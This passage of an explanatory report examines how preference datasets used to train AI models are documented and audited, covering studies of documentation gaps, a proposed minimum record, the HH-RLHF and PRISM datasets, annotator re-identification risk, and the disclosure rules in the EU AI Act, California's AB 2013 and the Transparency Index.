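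| The developer removed low-quality work | The rule for removal, and the number of labels before and after |

Where the annotators lived is the hardest thing to check, because no column in a file can prove it. The number of labels removed is easier to check, because the totals have to add up. If the developer collected 50,000 labels, then removed 4,000 from people who failed attention checks and 6,000 that expressed only a weak preference, 40,000 should remain. If an outsider counts only 38,500, 1,500 missing labels are unexplained.

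### How completely developers fill in the forms

Developers tend to document what a dataset contains better than how they made it. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four websites. Of these pages, 92 per cent described the records, but only 39 per cent explained how the developer had sampled, cleaned or labelled them. Just 8 per cent had information about the people who collected the data and their pay, and none explained what would happen to older versions. The missing details may appear in a paper, since the researchers looked only at the download pages.

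The design of the form affects what developers disclose. On Hugging Face, 44 per cent of the pages had some information about the people who processed or labelled the data, while no page on the other three websites did. Rondina and colleagues attribute the difference to Hugging Face's standard "dataset card", which has tags for this information. A website that hosts preference datasets could therefore probably get more developers to disclose the number of annotators by adding a box for it.

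Even on Hugging Face, dataset cards vary a lot in completeness. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that, across 321 cards, only 17 per cent of the content for the "Dataset Creation" sections was fully or partly present, compared with 68 per cent for the general description. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), which covers 7,433 cards, reports that all the recommended sections appeared in 86 per cent of cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets but in only 7.9 per cent of cards for datasets with no downloads. The second analysis identified sections by their titles, which are a poor guide to whether the text under them is detailed or true.

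Research papers have a similar gap. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. On a test set, the model agreed with the answers the researchers had settled on about as often as individual researchers had agreed with one another.

| Detail | Tasks for which the paper reported it |
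|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

An auditor would often know that a paper used crowdworkers but not what the researchers told them to do. The true reporting rates across the field may be lower, because the sample came from a search for papers that mention annotation prominently. Most of the tasks in the sample also weren't preference comparisons.

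A checklist alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. The field's main conferences introduced one in 2022 that asks authors about annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting had improved steadily since 2018, didn't jump substantially when the checklist was introduced, and improved more slowly afterwards. They couldn't observe what would have happened without the checklist, and some authors may have known about an earlier one from another conference.

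Papers also documented annotation less fully when it was done to evaluate a model than when it was done to build a dataset. This affects preference data because the same comparisons can serve both purposes, as Chatbot Arena's do.

Some of this checking can now run automatically. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) presents a schema that sorts annotators into experts, non-experts and AI models, and records whether the guidelines include instructions and examples. It also records where in the paper the information appears, so a person can look it up. But a developer that made up details about its annotators could still get a perfect score for completeness.

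### A minimum record for preference data

The table below is a proposed list of what a developer would have to keep for an outsider to repeat most of the tests in an audit. The entries are invented and use the question "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" Answer A commits to a view, and answer B hedges.

| Field | Example entry | Question it makes answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Source and version of the row | Row 0412, batch 3, dataset version 1.2 | Did anyone change the row after release, or mix in another source? |
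| Instructions in force | Guidelines version 2, used from 4 March, with the full text | Did the developer tell annotators to reward hedging? |
| Model and settings behind each answer | A: model X, version 2.1; B: model Y, version 1.0; both at temperature 1 | Do the labels mostly favour one model? |
| Pseudonymous annotator identifier | K7Q2 | Did the same person give two labels, and how many people did most of the work? |
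| Time and order shown | 6 March, 14:05; 37th item of the session; B on the left | Do choices drift, or depend on position? |
| Unmerged labels | K7Q2 slightly prefers B; M3D9 strongly prefers A; T5W1 slightly prefers B | How many people disagreed, and how strongly? |
| Repeated items | K7Q2 saw the pair again as item 81 and chose B | Would the person make the same choice again? |
| Log of filters and exclusions | Rule 4 removed 212 labels from people who failed two attention checks | Did cleaning change whose preferences remain? |

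To avoid copying all of this into every row, the developer can store each version of the instructions once and refer to it by number. When it corrects or reverses a label, it should add the new value and the reason instead of overwriting the old one. If it did this with red-teaming labels, auditors wouldn't have to work out which ones it had reversed.

The developer should keep annotators' characteristics in a separate file, linked to the labels by each annotator's identifier, so that it can publish the labels while restricting access to the personal details. It should generate the identifiers at random, because other clients of a labelling platform may recognise the platform's own worker numbers.

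If an AI judge gave the label, the documentation lists the judge's version, prompt and settings instead of an annotator's identifier. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also recommend reporting any decision rules, how the system handled long inputs, and how the researchers validated the results.

### What HH-RLHF and PRISM can answer

Neither dataset has the full minimum record, but PRISM comes much closer.

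| Audit question | HH-RLHF | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Which batch or study did a row come from? | Yes, if the auditor keeps the original folders | Yes |
| What had the developer told the annotators? | Partly. Anthropic published its guidance, but nobody outside can tell which labels came after it changed | Yes. Participants had no guidelines on what a good answer looks like |
| Which model wrote each answer? | Only the kind of model, from the batch | Yes |
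| Did two labels come from the same person? | No | Yes |
| Do choices drift or depend on order? | No | Partly. The data include the date of each conversation and the sequence of its turns |
| How much do people disagree about the same answers? | No | Rarely, because most participants wrote their own prompts |
| Would a person make the same choice again? | No | Only where a prompt and answer happened to recur |
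| Do groups of annotators differ? | No. The survey of workers was anonymous | Yes, if a group is large enough |
| What did the developer leave out? | Partly. Anthropic described its main filter but not how many comparisons the filter removed | Partly. The data show that 1,500 people took the survey and 1,396 went on to rate answers |

An auditor could use HH-RLHF to test a claim about which replies the labels favour, but not a claim about the people who preferred those replies. PRISM supports claims about its participants, but its census-matched samples are from the United Kingdom and the United States, so neither dataset supports a claim about adults in Ireland.

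A developer can fill some gaps years later. NVIDIA first released only average scores for HelpSteer2 and later added the individual annotations. Xu, Santosh and Plank point this out in a paper that urges other developers to release theirs.

### The risk of identifying annotators

The record that lets an auditor compare groups can also expose the people in them. Imagine a dataset with 1,000 annotators from Ireland that lists each person's county (26 options), five-year age band (12), gender (2) and religion (5). That makes 26 × 12 × 2 × 5 = 3,120 combinations. If people were spread evenly across them, the chance that nobody else in the dataset shared a given annotator's combination would be

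(1 − 1/3,120)⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 73 per cent

Real annotators are not spread evenly across demographic groups, so the overall figure would be lower. But an annotator from a small county and a minority religion would almost certainly be the only one with that combination.

A record that is unique in a dataset doesn't always identify the annotator. Suppose only one annotator is a woman in her early seventies from Leitrim who belongs to a minority religion, and 20 women in the country fit that description. A stranger has a one in 20 chance of guessing which of them she is. But a neighbour who knows she did the work can pick out her record and read every choice she made, including those about abortion.

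If the developer drops county and religion and uses three age bands, only six combinations remain, averaging 167 people each. An auditor could still compare older and younger annotators but couldn't test a claim about religious people. The developer should therefore decide which claims it wants others to check before it chooses the categories.

Even coarse demographic categories can reveal an individual's answers. If all 12 men over 55 who judged a pair chose the same answer, anyone who knows that a particular man was among them also knows his choice. Free text is harder to protect. PRISM participants described their values in their own words, and someone in a similar study might mention their employer in a prompt. Anyone who recognised them from the message could then read everything else under the same identifier.

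Díaz and colleagues advise developers to take extra care that published demographics don't make annotators identifiable. They also ask whether annotators knew how the developer would release the data, and whether they can withdraw their contributions later. If an annotator withdraws, the developer can issue a new version of the dataset and log how many labels it deleted, but it can't delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

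Some information isn't worth collecting. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want papers on subjective tasks to report annotators' relevant characteristics, which can include political orientation, but they warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive details when that would be unnecessary or unsafe. Researchers building a dataset about code comments, for example, probably don't need to ask annotators their religion.

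### Four ways to give outsiders access

A developer doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open release of annotator-level data | Every question the record can answer, as often as they like | Nobody can undo the release if it exposes an annotator |
| Open release with coarse categories | Individual consistency, and differences between broad groups | Small groups disappear |
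| Controlled access, in which approved researchers analyse the data on a secure system | Differences between narrower groups | The developer may turn away its critics |
| Independent auditor | Recruitment and payment records as well as labels | The public has to trust an auditor whom the developer usually pays |

For most preference datasets, it makes sense to combine public release with controlled access. The developer could publish the labels with random identifiers and two or three coarse characteristics of each annotator, and keep the detailed file for approved researchers. A university or statistics office could decide who gets access, so that the developer couldn't limit it to friendly researchers. Controlled access also makes an annotator's withdrawal more meaningful, because there is only one copy of the detailed file to change.

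IBM said the auditing firm Schellman had direct access to its training data as part of certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. This is good evidence that a company can give an auditor access to its data without publishing it. But this kind of certification concerns how a company runs its AI work, so it isn't evidence about anyone's values. An auditor's report is useful for a representation claim only if the auditor tested that claim and published the method.

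### Cost and trade secrets

Keeping the minimum record is cheap compared with buying the labels. Labelling software can log the time, order, model and identifier automatically. Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract for preference data, and repeating 5 per cent of the items would add about $25,000 if the price rose in proportion. Reviewing the data for personal information and running a secure system would cost more, and a small university team might reasonably settle for coarse categories.

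Disclosure is much easier if a developer plans for it in advance. Vendors' default terms often prohibit publication, so the developer has to negotiate permission before signing. It also has to ask annotators for consent while it can still reach them.

Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing some fields than others. A competitor could learn a lot from detailed instructions or from hundreds of thousands of prompts and answers on difficult tasks, but would learn much less from the number of annotators, their countries, or the share of labels that came from the busiest 20. A company that withholds its instructions, prompts and answers for commercial reasons could still publish these facts about its annotators.

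Wan and colleagues found that companies differ enormously in what they disclose about how they build models. IBM earned all 34 of the Transparency Index's points in this area, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The researchers conclude that disclosure is largely each company's choice. That is plausible for data in general, but IBM is a weak example for preference data because it reported acquiring no new data from people, so it had less to protect than a company that spends millions on human labels.

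### When the documentation is false

Annotators can lie about where they live, vendors can pass work to people the developer doesn't know about, and developers can make things up. Detailed documentation won't prevent this, but it makes lying harder because false entries have to be consistent with one another and with evidence held elsewhere, such as payment records.

An independent auditor can also contact annotators directly. If 10 per cent of the annotators in a file don't exist, a random sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one fake (1 − 0.9³⁰). Invented annotators won't reply, but neither will real ones who have changed address, so the auditor would need to compare the response rate with that of similar surveys or ask the vendor for proof that it paid those who didn't answer.

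Two assessments of annotation companies show how much an outside check depends on the company's cooperation. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that rates working conditions, gave Sama, which operates in Kenya and Uganda, 3 out of 10. It didn't find enough evidence that Sama met many of the thresholds, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that conditions were bad on every point. Another company, HITL, got 6 out of 10 after it put the assessors in touch with its subcontractors, who met with them and supplied evidence. These assessments cover labour standards rather than values, but an auditor trying to confirm who labelled a dataset would probably need the same kind of access, because a developer may know only what its vendor has reported.

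A developer that won't publish a dataset can at least make later tampering detectable by publishing a hash of the file before training. An auditor who gains access two years later can recompute the hash and check whether the file has changed. This doesn't detect data that was already false when the file was hashed.

### What the law and the Transparency Index cover

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The template covers every stage of training, including alignment, so a provider may have to mention that it used preference data. It divides data by source: public datasets, data from third parties, web pages, user data, synthetic data and other sources. It has no questions about how many people labeled the data, who they were or what instructions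 they followed.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including those for fine-tuning. For a labelled dataset, the developer must describe the types of labels. It must also disclose when the data was collected and whether it cleaned or modified the data. These requirements cover preference labels more directly than the European template does, but a developer could meet them by writing that its labels record which of two answers a person preferred, without giving any information about that person.

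The December 2025 edition of the Transparency Index, which is voluntary, comes closer to covering annotators than either law does. Three of its 100 indicators concern new data from people. The scoring notes, which appear in the report on IBM, explain what a company must disclose to earn each point.

| Indicator | What earns the point | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The five largest sources of new human data, such as an internal team or a vendor | The number of annotators and their shares of the labels |
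| Instructions | What the company told each source to do | Which version applied to which labels |
| Labour practices | Pay, legal or safety protections, and any country with at least 25 per cent of the workers | Age, religion, politics and every other characteristic |

The notes count human preference labels for RLHF as new human data. But a company that trains on an existing public preference dataset can report it simply as a public dataset, so these three questions wouldn't apply to the people who labelled HH-RLHF. A company can also earn the point for labour practices by disclosing that it doesn't know what they are, which may be honest but gives an auditor no information about the workers. IBM earned all three points by stating that it had acquired no new human data.

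In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), few companies did well on the broader set of 12 indicators about acquiring data, and the average score was 31 per cent. OpenAI earned one of the 12 points, Anthropic three, and Google and Meta four each. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 30 per cent agreed to submit a report for that edition, down from 74 per cent in 2024.

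A company could comply with both laws and earn every point in the Index without disclosing that 20 people had supplied most of its preference labels.
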